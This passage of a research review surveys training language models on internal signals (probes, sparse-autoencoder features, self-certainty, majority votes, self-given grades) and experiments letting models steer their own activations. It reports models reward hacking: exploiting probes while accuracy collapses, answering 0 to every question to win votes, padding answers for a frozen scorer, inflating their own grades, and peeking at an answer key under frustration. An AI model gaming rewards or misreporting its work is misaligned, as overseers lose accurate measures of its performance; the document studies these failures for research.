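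In another experiment, the probe selected which four of every eight attempts the model would learn from, while the program still set the reward. Accuracy was again about the same as with ordinary training, but the model gave half as many answers per attempt. The probe therefore still influenced behaviour when it only selected examples.

A third use of the probe would be as the baseline that the learning rule subtracts from the reward. A baseline that doesn't depend on the answer being scored makes learning less noisy without changing which answers it favours on average. Yeung and Ramaswamy argue from this that the probe would be safe as a baseline. Their argument is sound, but they did not test it. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trained with a baseline predicted from the model's own hidden states. Its method needs only two attempts per question, whereas some other methods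 need large groups of attempts.

#### Credit for individual words

In a larger experiment, *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoder features to decide which parts of an answer deserve credit. Ordinary training on mathematics rewards every word of a correct answer equally, including the irrelevant ones. In *SAEPO*, the model answered each question several times, and the researchers sorted its answers into right and wrong. A token (a word or piece of a word) earned extra credit if its active features resembled those in the right answers more than those in the wrong ones, and lost credit if the reverse was true. The model still received the usual reward for a correct final answer.

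The autoencoder was fixed, but its input came from the model being trained, not a frozen copy. Even so, average accuracy rose for all three models tested and with both training algorithms. These gains ranged from 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points on six mathematics benchmarks and from 0.5 to 5.6 points on two programming benchmarks.

On the smallest model, ordinary training gave an average mathematics score of 35.6%, and the feature scores raised it to 38.7%. In two controls, comparing raw activations instead of features gave 36.5%, and reversing the sign of the feature scores gave 25.5%, so the direction of the signal mattered.

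Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the score responds to correct reasoning. They planted single errors in 304 answers and repaired single errors in 120 others. On average, the score of the edited words fell by 0.58 standard deviations for a planted error and rose by 0.16 for a repair. If the score fell whenever text was edited, the repairs would have lowered it too.

This reader compares fresh right and wrong answers at every update, a protection that the Stanford probe lacked. If the model started adding orderly phrases to all its answers, the phrases would appear equally often in right and wrong ones and would soon stop being rewarded, whereas a fixed probe would keep rewarding them.

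Other recent methods also keep the task in the reward. *Right Makes Might* (2026) rewards similar hidden states only among correct answers. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) adjusts the task reward with a small network that reads hidden states and attention, which records the earlier words the model is drawing on. The paper makes this adjustment because different internal processes can produce the same text and so earn the same task reward. The drawback is that the adjusted reward can rise without any change in the text.

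### Predicting success and causing it

A feature predicts success if it is more active when the model succeeds. It causes success if changing it changes how often the model succeeds. A feature that only predicts success is enough for choosing among finished answers, but training also changes the answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 arithmetic problems. It writes 50 tidy answers, of which 35 are right, and 50 untidy ones, of which 15 are right. Its accuracy is 50%, but someone who keeps only the tidy answers gets 70% accuracy. If training then rewards tidiness until all 100 answers are tidy, and tidiness doesn't help with the arithmetic, accuracy stays at 50%. It could fall if the model stops checking its arithmetic to make room for headings.

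Many features that seem to mark good reasoning may instead mark completeness or formatting. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026, *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*) trained an autoencoder on reasoning that had earned high or low rewards. Its features separated the two groups well, but mostly by how complete the solution was. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that the features that grew most consistently with reward in ordinary training mainly marked paragraph breaks, formatting and the boundaries between steps.

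*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a small example of the same gap in Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. Some of the model's sparse autoencoder features had been associated with success in a pilot test. The researchers had the robot choose whichever candidate movements scored highest on those features, without training the model further. The chosen movements scored well above random ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as with random choices. The unmodified model succeeded in all four. Four episodes are too few to measure how much harm the selection did, but the higher score came with no sign of better performance.

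#### Testing for a causal role

In a more direct test, Yeung and Ramaswamy steered the model by adding their probe's direction to its activations, and compared the effect with that of a random direction. Before they used the probe as a reward, its direction did no better overall than the random one. After the failed training run, accuracy was 8.3 points higher with the probe's direction than with the random one. They conclude that training had made the probe's direction partly causal.

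The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Without steering, the damaged model was right 23.7% of the time. Steering with the probe's direction raised this only to 25.3%, while the random direction lowered it to 17.0%, which accounts for most of the 8.3-point gap between them. With about 100 test cases, differences of this size can easily occur by chance. At double the strength, the probe's direction did worse than the random one.

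A feature can be a good reward without causing success. The features that rewarded Gemma belonged to a frozen copy, so they could not have caused anything inside the model in training. Wolf and colleagues used a probe built for one family of models to train models from two other families, and the share of useful exercises still rose. But good work has to raise the reading, and little else should. *SAEPO* tested part of this by editing the reasoning and observing the score.

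### What separates the successes from the failures

| Experiment | Reader | Copy it reads | What else is in the reward | Result on the real task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Probes for good corrections and retractions | Frozen original | Checks for readability and specificity | 10% fewer false claims alone, 58% with the probes running |
| Wolf and colleagues | Probe for useful difficulty | Frozen original | Validity check | Share of useful programming puzzles about doubled |
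| Zhao and colleagues | Sparse autoencoder features | Model in training | Correct final answer | Average accuracy up by 0.5 to 6.6 points |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy, probe alone | Probe for correctness | Latest version, reloaded each round | Nothing | Accuracy down from 29% to 7% in one run |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy, combined | The same probe | Not a deciding factor, since wrong answers stay capped | Correct final answer | About as good as ordinary training |
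| Hajrullahu | Formula for changes in hidden states | The model's own states | Nothing | Collapse in two models, no stable gain in a third |

The comparison within the Stanford project is the most informative, because the model, the probe and the number of steps stayed the same. Keeping the correct answer in the reward made the difference between 7% and 61%. However, this is a single student project on a very small model, and nobody repeated the reward experiments on the larger model available. The Munich thesis suggests the same conclusion but has the formatting problem. The papers on Gemma, exercises and *SAEPO* are larger and better controlled, although Goodfire has a commercial interest in its method. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, Goodfire has since announced a training platform and used it to reproduce the Gemma work.

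The Stanford project used a much weaker KL penalty than the Gemma project, with a weight of 0.001 compared with 0.02, and a learning rate ten times higher. Both would have let the Stanford model move away from its original behaviour faster. The amount of training doesn't explain why Gemma fared better, because Gemma held up over 360 updates on batches of 32,768, while the Stanford model failed within 100 updates on batches of 128. The Gemma reward also had no exact check on the answer, so training can hold up without one.

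The probes' training examples may matter as much. About 73% of the graded corrections used to train Gemma's correction probe were failures, and many of them must have looked plausible. Training would therefore have favored a probe that could distinguish correcting an error from only sounding as if one had. Yeung and Ramaswamy note that their probe's training data included no deliberately matched examples of orderly but wrong reasoning. They suggest rewriting right and wrong solutions in the same plain style before training a probe, but have not tried it.

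*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* offers another explanation, that a model can easily state what it knows and admit ignorance otherwise. The Stanford model could also do its task, since it already solved more than half of its puzzles at the start of one failed run. But when Gemma didn't know the answer, it could honestly retract a claim and still earn up to 0.62, whereas a model that can't solve a Countdown puzzle has no honest way to earn a high score.

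The essay's title refers to a warning among AI safety researchers against using a model's internals in training at all. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that training on a monitor's reading can make the monitor less informative. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that the possible safety benefit justifies the research, but leaves open whether developers should use such methods on the most capable models. The essay on the forbidden technique recommends keeping some measures of good behaviour out of training, so that they can still reveal when the trained ones have stopped working. In the Stanford project, the checking program revealed the failure of a run that would otherwise have seemed to produce a model that was right 99% of the time.

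## Rewards for surprise, confidence and self-given grades

Designers can also base a reward on what the learner expects or believes. A curiosity reward is high when an agent fails to predict what happens next, and a confidence reward is high when a language model is sure of what it writes. Both are easy to provide because neither requires known correct answers, and both have produced useful results at first. The curiosity reward stops working when the agent can find surprises that teach it nothing, and the confidence reward stops working when the model can become sure of wrong answers.

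### Curiosity without a score

Researchers have rewarded agents for their own prediction errors since the early 1990s. One network learns to predict what the agent will observe after each action, while the policy learns to choose actions whose results that network predicts badly. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the reward

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

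where x is the current screen, a is the action and x′ is the next screen. φ(x′) is a numerical summary of the next screen, and f(x, a) is the network's prediction of that summary. The reward is internal because the same event brings less of it once the agent can predict the event.

Burda and colleagues tried this in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and hid both the score and the end-of-game signal from the agents. With the best-performing type of summary, the curious agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, a long rally leaves a pattern the agent has not seen before, so seeking new patterns also earns points. The agent avoids losing because a loss brings back the opening screen, which it can already predict. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies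 became so long that they broke the game emulator.

Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity worked so well because game designers lead players from one new sight to the next and award points along the way. Where points and novelty don't go together, there is no reason to expect the internal reward to produce a good score. In a few games, the curious agent did worse than random play.

### The noisy television

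The same researchers built a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last one. An agent trained on this reward alone never found it, but an agent with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

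The television traps the agent because prediction errors have two sources, ignorance and randomness, and learning removes only the first. Suppose its screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 however long the agent watches. The error in a corridor might start at 1, but it falls towards zero as the agent learns the corridor. Once everything else is familiar, the screen offers the most reward in the maze.

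The agent's prediction error is still an accurate measurement, so this is ordinary reward hacking rather than wireheading. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies it the same way.

Later designs try to reward the agent only for reducing its ignorance. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the first of these to 1991. That design rewarded a fall in prediction error, which a random screen never provides. A later design summarised the screen using only features that help to work out the agent's last action. This ignores noise that the agent can't affect, but it fails if the agent can change the screen with a remote control. In random network distillation, the agent predicts how a fixed, randomly initialised network will respond to the current screen, instead of predicting the future. That response is deterministic, so the error falls each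 time the agent sees the same image, but an endless supply of new images could still trap the agent.

Another fix, proposed in *BAMDP Shaping*, is to reward the change in prediction error from one step to the next. If the error is 5 in front of the television and 1 elsewhere, the agent gains 4 when it turns towards the screen, gets nothing while it watches, and loses 4 when it turns away. If future reward isn't discounted, the total for the visit is zero.

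*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests agents in a grid of 900 cells, half of which show a new random pattern on every visit. The oldest form of curiosity, a 1991 design that rewards raw prediction error, left an average error of 7.11 on the predictable half after 35,000 steps. The unavoidable error on the random half is about 7.07, so the agent had learned almost nothing about the predictable cells. The other 1991 design, which rewards improvement in prediction, reduced the error on those cells to 2.94. *Curiosity-Critic* builds on this second design by rewarding cumulative improvement in the agent's predictions.

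### Two formulas for confidence

A confidence reward reverses the sign: the learner gains by being more certain. At each position in an answer, a language model assigns a probability p to every token in its vocabulary. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

H = −Σ p · ln p

An entropy reward is minus H, averaged over the positions in the answer. Self-certainty instead measures how far the probabilities are from being equal. For a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

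self-certainty = −(1/V) · Σ ln(V · p)

and the reward again averages this over positions. Suppose a vocabulary has only four tokens.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 99.7%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.02 | 3.80 |

Entropy can't fall below zero, so the entropy reward has almost reached its maximum by the last row. Self-certainty has no maximum, and it keeps rising as the unlikely tokens become less likely. Neither formula includes the correct answer, so a model that is 97% sure of a wrong token gets the same reward as one that is 97% sure of the right one.

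### Early gains without an answer key

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, a method that uses self-certainty as the only reward. The small open model Qwen2.5-3B wrote seven answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and training made an answer more likely if its self-certainty was above the average for that problem. They compared the result with ordinary training on correct answers.

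| Reward in training | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training on self-certainty worked almost as well as training on correct answers for mathematics and better for code, although neither model had practised code during this training. The Intuitor model, which was trained on self-certainty, began to reason in words before it wrote a program. The method also worked on larger models. It raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-14B from 67.4% to 77.0%, compared with 75.8% for training on correct answers. Random rewards made the 3-billion-parameter model much worse, so not just any reward would have produced these gains.

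Some of the improvement was in following instructions. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on school mathematics before training, because it responded to chat prompts with repetitive nonsense. After one pass through the problems with Intuitor, which took 58 updates, it scored 71.1%. Those updates gave it no correct answers to learn from, so they can hardly have taught it arithmetic and must mostly have brought out what it could already do.

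#### Voting on the answer

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, measures a model's confidence by the agreement among its answers. It uses the reward that He and colleagues analysed, in which an attempt earns 1 only if it matches the model's most common answer. This reward is computed from finished answers, not activations, but it still depends on what the model believes, because the model produces all the answers being compared.

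The method trains a model on the questions of a test without their answers. *TTRL* reports that the trained model can outperform the original model's majority vote, and that it comes close to a model trained on the true answers to those questions.

A model rewarded for agreeing with the most common of its own answers can become more accurate than that vote, because a wrong vote can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose the right answer is 7, and eight attempts give 5, 5, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The vote picks 5, so three wrong answers are rewarded, but the other five are also wrong and correctly earn 0. Practice on one question can also improve the answers to others, so later votes may be better than earlier ones.

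### Falling accuracy and rising reward

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several Qwen models with rewards based on self-certainty and two forms of entropy. Scores generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined as training continued, in some cases to below where they had started. In some runs the answers suddenly became very short and training broke down.

The early gains came partly from better formatting. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 291 of about 500 test problems, but it gave 31 of those answers in the wrong format. After 20 updates it solved 289, all but one in the right format. A program that accepts only the right format would have counted 28 more correct answers, although the model solved two fewer problems. Zhang and colleagues say that the total fell to 235 after 40 updates. Their breakdown adds up to 261, which would still be a clear decline.

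The proposed explanation for the later decline is overconfidence. As training went on, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of these words fell by more than a third over 80 updates. It also fell during the early improvement, so a drop alone doesn't indicate damage. Reconsidering less helps a model that would otherwise keep going back and forth until it runs out of space, but not one that already commits to an answer too early.

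This seems to conflict with Intuitor's results for the same model and training problems, but Intuitor's mathematics scores were slightly higher after 10 updates (81.1% and 61.8%) than at the end of training, and its small-model runs lasted only 58 updates. The training settings also matter. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then got worse, until they cut the learning rate to a third.

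#### The same answer to every question

Majority voting can fail more dramatically. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching the majority answer among its 32 attempts at each question. The model's accuracy on unseen competition problems peaked at about double its level before training. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model now wrote essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Because its attempts agreed, nearly all of them earned the full reward.

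*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a stranger case in Qwen2.5-3B after 846 updates. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. It also correctly derived the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. It could evidently still do the science, but its reward no longer depended on reporting the result.

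This is decoupling, and it also fits the definition of wireheading used here. The vote was supposed to measure which answer was probably correct, but the model made it useless for that by always voting for 0.

### Why the likelier answers have to be right

Confidence training mostly strengthens preferences that the model already has. Suppose a test has two kinds of questions. On straightforward questions, the model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On misleading ones, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 100% on the straightforward questions and falls to zero on the misleading ones.

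| Straightforward questions | Misleading questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 51% | 70% |
| 30 | 70 | 39% | 30% |

The reward rises in both cases. In this example, training helps only if at least 43 of the 100 questions are straightforward, and there is no way to tell from the reward whether that many are.

He et al. saw this strengthening when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with an entropy reward on 25 problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in its original answer, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or the reverse.

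*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of a majority vote into two parts. One part comes from bad luck in a small sample, and more attempts would reduce it. The other comes from a real preference for a wrong answer, which more attempts would only confirm and which in general nobody can detect without outside information. The paper's method therefore deals only with the first part. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

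Strengthening old preferences can't explain the whole collapse, though. In the unfavourable case above, accuracy falls to 30%, not to nearly zero. A model that answers 0 to every question has replaced its original preferences with a single new one.

### How long training lasts and what predicts collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five different confidence rewards, and each failed differently. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Entropy rewards led to repetition, because a model can easily predict text it is repeating. Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

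Comparing these experiments by the total number of questions used (updates multiplied by questions per update) is fairer than comparing them by updates alone, because some use far more questions per update than others.

| Experiment | Reward | Questions used in training (with repeats) | What happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Self-certainty or entropy | About 2,600 | Accuracy generally began to fall |
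| Zhao and colleagues | Self-certainty | About 7,400 | No clear fall before training ended |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Majority vote | 6,400 to 9,600 | Accuracy peaked, then collapsed |
| He and colleagues | Confidence reward with the most stable settings | Nearly 70,000 | Training collapsed |

#### The number of different questions

Training on a smaller set of problems is safer. He and colleagues gave every run 600 updates but varied the number of different problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. With 32 problems, the model soon gives the same answer to a given problem every time. All its attempts then earn the same reward, and since training compares attempts with one another, the model stops learning from them. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still vary, and the model can make its answers consistent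 on all of them by giving one answer to every problem.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) tests this explanation more directly. According to the paper, training on one problem also changes the answers to others, and these side effects add up in a shared direction. Removing that direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse. The number of problems needed to trigger collapse is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the coupling between them, so doubling the coupling would cut that number to about a quarter.

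Training a model to agree with itself can also improve its answers to other problems. He and colleagues trained a model this way on 32 problems where its majority answer was almost always wrong, and its scores on separate competition problems still improved. The model's confidence therefore has to favor correct answers on the questions where it will be used, which may not be the ones it trains on.

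#### The starting model

Zhang and colleagues blended a base model, trained only to predict text, with a version trained to follow instructions. Blends with an initial entropy of about 0.49 or more improved under self-certainty training, but those at 0.44 or below hardly did. Low entropy means a model is already confident, so making it more confident helps little.

However, an unsure model also collapses more easily. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* reports more collapse in models with higher initial entropy and none in models that start out confident, even with much longer training. He and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable, which seems too strong, at least for models that begin with good answers and confidence in them. One of their models, which had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, kept more than 80% of its rewards accurate throughout. The base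 version of Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 updates.

He and colleagues use the time to collapse to test the starting model. They count the updates until fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate, using harsh settings to speed up the collapse. Across seven models the count ranged from 14 to 195, and models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. Checking whether a reward is accurate requires correct answers, although He and colleagues say the test needs none.

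#### Warning signs and safeguards

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the votes starts to fall before the model's performance does. When the researchers removed the wrong votes from training, performance stayed stable, which suggests that wrong votes cause the collapse. A small set of questions with known answers can therefore give a warning. Shafayat and colleagues found that holding back 1% of DAPO was enough to let them stop training near its best point. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse considerably.

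Freezing the source of the reward worked in one study and failed in another. When Shafayat and colleagues took all their votes from the original model before training began, accuracy rose about as much as with fresh votes, and training was much more stable. But when Zhao and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model score self-certainty, the model in training learned to exploit it after about 100 updates. After solving the problem, the model added another one that was already solved, which raised its average score. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed, which didn't happen when the current model did the scoring.

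The difference probably arises because a frozen model's stored vote rewards one final answer to each question, so extra text can't raise the reward, while a frozen scorer rates any text. Training against the scorer therefore has far more ways to produce a useless answer with a high score.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to raise self-certainty directly, through the reading term that ordinary policy-gradient training leaves out. Accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed.

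Newer methods are more selective. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces the average self-certainty of an answer with a vote among comparisons at several levels of certainty. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a safeguard that activates when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. It concludes that such methods reduce the tendency to confirm mistakes, but that the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

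### When the model writes its own grade

A model can also evaluate its own work in words. Africa and Ting had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B do three tasks: judge whether a film review was positive, solve single-digit arithmetic problems, and summarise a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used 100 examples. They compared three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
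|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | The same external score |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The honest and self-grade conditions used the same grading prompt, so any difference between them comes from whether the model's grade set the reward. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. When the grade set the reward, inflation reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Llama's accuracy on summaries was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control condition, so the model had become worse at the task as well as inflating its grades.

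Summaries may have fared worst because the model had more to gain by inflating their grades. A model that honestly grades a summary at 0.20 gives up 0.80 of the available reward, whereas one that solves three-quarters of its arithmetic problems gives up only 0.25 on average by grading honestly. Africa and Ting similarly suggest that a guaranteed reward becomes attractive earlier when the honest reward is low or uncertain.

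Separating the grade from the reward removed much but not all of the inflation. In the honest condition, inflation was still about 0.55 on summaries, while on the other two tasks it was close to zero or negative. Africa and Ting interpret the remaining gap as overconfidence that exists without any incentive. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The external score, ROUGE, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. A model that gave such a summary 0.7 would look overconfident even if a human reader agreed with the grade.

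The honest condition also gave the model no incentive to grade itself honestly. Whenever the external score was high, the update reinforced both the answer and the grade, whether or not the grade was accurate. A model that wrote "1.0" under every summary received no penalty for it. Rewarding grades for matching the external score would test whether training can remove the overconfidence.

A written grade is an output, and this experiment didn't measure how the model's activations represented the quality of its work. A model could write a top grade while its activations still represented the summary as poor. The inflation therefore shows that training changed what the model reported, but not that the model came to believe its summaries were good.

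Models can learn from self-given grades when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues had models solve Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the Stanford probe experiments, and then judge their own solutions under a separate prompt. For the base models, reward accuracy dropped at around 200 updates, as if training had begun to exploit the judge, then recovered while the number of puzzles solved kept rising. An instruction-trained model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

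Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral inflated its grades even on single-digit arithmetic, which is also easy to check. Africa and Ting's updates directly reinforced writing a high grade, which may matter more. Repeating their experiment with updates that train only the answers, not the grading step, would show how much that reinforcement matters.

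## Language models offered control over their own internal states

In the training experiments, an algorithm made lasting changes to a model's weights based on the model's own state or opinions. Other researchers gave trained models choices without changing their weights. Some gave a model tools to alter its own activations, and others let it choose among images, including some designed to be as attractive to it as possible. Models ignored the tools during ordinary work and sometimes used them when a conversation was going badly, but they kept returning to the designed images.

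### Forty ways to change state

In April 2026, Sauers and colleagues let the language model Kimi K2 strengthen a sparse autoencoder feature in its own activations. The steering took effect as soon as Kimi called the tool, and Kimi could experiment as often as it liked. They then asked Kimi to rate its own emotional state from 0 to 100, ignoring the topic of the text. Kimi's rating of a state may not reflect whether it would choose to be in that state.

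Two months later, Black and Bloom of UK AISI published their experiment with 40 steering vectors. They had done most of the work in two or three days at a hackathon. The vectors covered emotions, ways of thinking, real and fictional drugs, and a few odd concepts such as "goblins". For each vector, a language model wrote about 150 stories with a narrator in the named state. Black and Bloom averaged Qwen's activations over these stories and subtracted the average for stories with a neutral narrator. So the "caffeine" vector adds whatever Qwen associates with a caffeinated narrator, which need not resemble what caffeine does to a brain.

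In free play, the models could take any vector at any dose and clear the effects whenever they wanted. To catch runaway doses, a monitor cleared the steering the first time a model's text broke down and ended the session the second time. Black and Bloom described the vectors as drugs in some sessions, and as cognitive aids or simply vectors in others. They ran a placebo version of each.

Both models most often chose "creative", "focused" and "curious", each about twice as often as any other vector. An assistant trained to be helpful might pick these for their names alone. Comparing real steering with the placebo shows whether the steering itself affected later choices. Qwen3-32B, the larger model, chose about the same mix of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant vectors in both cases. For Qwen3-8B, real steering roughly tripled the share of unpleasant vectors, such as "melancholic" and "dissociated",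 a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

So the steering influenced the smaller model's choices, but it pushed them towards low moods. Qwen3-8B also took repeat doses much more often than the larger model, and took more extra doses of "melancholic" than of some pleasant vectors. A learner seeking pleasure probably wouldn't do this. One possible explanation is that gloomy steering leads to gloomy text, which a gloomy choice naturally continues. Black and Bloom suggest that the model may have been testing whether opposite vectors cancel out. The order of the choices gives this slight support. After "anhedonic" (unable to feel pleasure), the models chose "blissful" nearly four times as often as usual, though this happened only ten times.

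A model can learn to prefer a state only if the state leaves a trace the model can use. Black and Bloom tested for such a trace by steering a model while it processed a conversation with placeholder text in place of its replies. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which of ten vectors they had applied. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Access to the steered part of the cache raised the probability of a correct answer by 14.3 percentage points for the larger model and 8.2 for the smaller one. Steering therefore left a usable trace, but it was weak, and the models could not identify some vectors at all.

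### Self-steering during a task

Black and Bloom also offered a smaller selection of vectors to Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B while the models solved school mathematics problems. In about 1,000 runs where steering was optional, neither model used it. When the instructions required steering, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by up to 42 percentage points, while Qwen3-32B's stayed between 82% and 84%.

In one test, a simulated user rejected every answer for five rounds, whether or not it was right, and some of the problems were impossible to solve. Qwen3-8B steered itself in about 10% of runs when the user was neutral or aggressive, but in up to 68% when the user was sarcastic. Black and Bloom call this self-medication. Qwen3-32B steered itself in fewer than 10% of runs whatever the user's tone.

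The 68% figure counts runs in which the model steered itself at least once. Before it first steered itself, the model had not experienced any vector in that conversation, and it had no memory of earlier ones. The conversation and the tool's description must therefore have led it to try one, rather than any reward from the state itself. Hostility can't fully explain the decision, since an aggressive user had little effect. Sarcasm may have encouraged the model to play along with the odd tools it was offered.

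In the frustration condition, Black and Bloom cut the menu to mostly productivity vectors plus two deliberately strange ones, "dumbed_down" and "ego_death". Qwen3-8B's second most common choice was "dumbed_down", which it essentially never took in free play, and it took "ego_death" fairly often. The smaller menu makes these choices less striking, because each strange vector had far fewer competitors than in free play. In some runs the model took "honest" and then told the user more bluntly that the problem was impossible, which looks more like an attempt to deal with the user than an escape from a bad state.

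Rejection can change a model's behaviour without any steering tools. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found that repeatedly rejecting the answers of Google's Gemma 3 27B raised several measures of frustration and made it more likely to break rules. For example, the rate at which it looked at an answer key rose by 38 points. Fine-tuning the model on its own narrated solutions reduced both effects. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that a sarcastic user could have altered more about Qwen than its choice of vector. Jhaveri and colleagues also surveyed other studies and concluded that states arising naturally in conversation are weaker and less consistent than those produced by steering.

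### Escaping a bad state

When a tool's name doesn't describe what it does, a model has less information about the tool apart from its effects. Berg and Kaiser told OLMo-2-32B only that they were applying an "adjustment" to its internals. The model first wrote two replies without steering and two with it. Berg and Kaiser then turned off the steering and gave the model one tool to apply the adjustment and another to remove it. Over the next eight rounds, the model could use either tool while reporting how things were going. From the second round on, the steering came back unless the model intervened.

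| Steering in place | Share of turns on which the model removed it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | about 35% |
| Negative, half strength | about 21% |
| Random direction, full strength | about 7% |
| Positive | 4% to 5% |

The model removed negative steering far more often than random steering, and more often still when the negative steering was at full strength. It showed a much weaker tendency to seek positive steering. After exposure to the strongest positive state, it reapplied the steering at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% after exposure without steering. Each condition had 200 conversations, so the difference was 27 against 20, which could easily arise by chance.

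In one conversation, the model wrote that it had no personal experiences and removed negative steering in the same turn. Training strongly shapes what a model writes about itself, so Berg and Kaiser rely on its choices instead. But the model also wrote a reply in every round, and negative steering presumably made these replies gloomy, so it may have removed the steering because its writing had gone wrong. The random directions don't rule this out, since they need not make the writing gloomy.

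#### A preference with the text held constant

In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser had a model describe two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each without steering. They then had it process the finished conversation again, steering it only during the passages about one zone. Afterward they turned the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. Every version of the conversation contained the same words, so only the stored traces of the steering could affect its choice.

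In five of the seven models tested, more positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and more negative steering made it less likely. The effect reversed when the models were asked which zone to avoid. The design is based on conditioned place preference, in which an animal returns to a place where it had been in a good state, much as Olds's first rat did.

An animal's place preference normally comes from its own states, but the models also formed preferences from visits described as someone else's. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages to describe visits by someone called Maya, then steered the models as they processed the passages. In the three models tested, this changed the model's own choice about as much as steering it during its own visits did. The steering also changed what the models predicted about Sam, who had never been to either zone. The models seem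 to have stored a good or bad quality of the place rather than a memory of how they had felt there.

The effect was nearly absent in OLMo-2-32B before it had learned to follow instructions. Most of it appeared during direct preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The steering direction barely changed between stages, so training apparently connected an existing representation of good and bad to the model's choices. Berg and Kaiser point out that a mechanical explanation like this would not count against an animal having a stake in its states, but they don't claim that the models feel anything.

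### Images and texts made to be preferred

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Ren, Li and colleagues searched for inputs that a model would prefer to anything else, instead of editing the model's activations. They call these inputs euphorics, and the opposite kind dysphorics.

They began by repeatedly asking models which of two experiences made them happier or less sad. From the answers they gave each experience a score with an average μ and a spread σ. In the standard version of such a model, the probability of preferring A to B is

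P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

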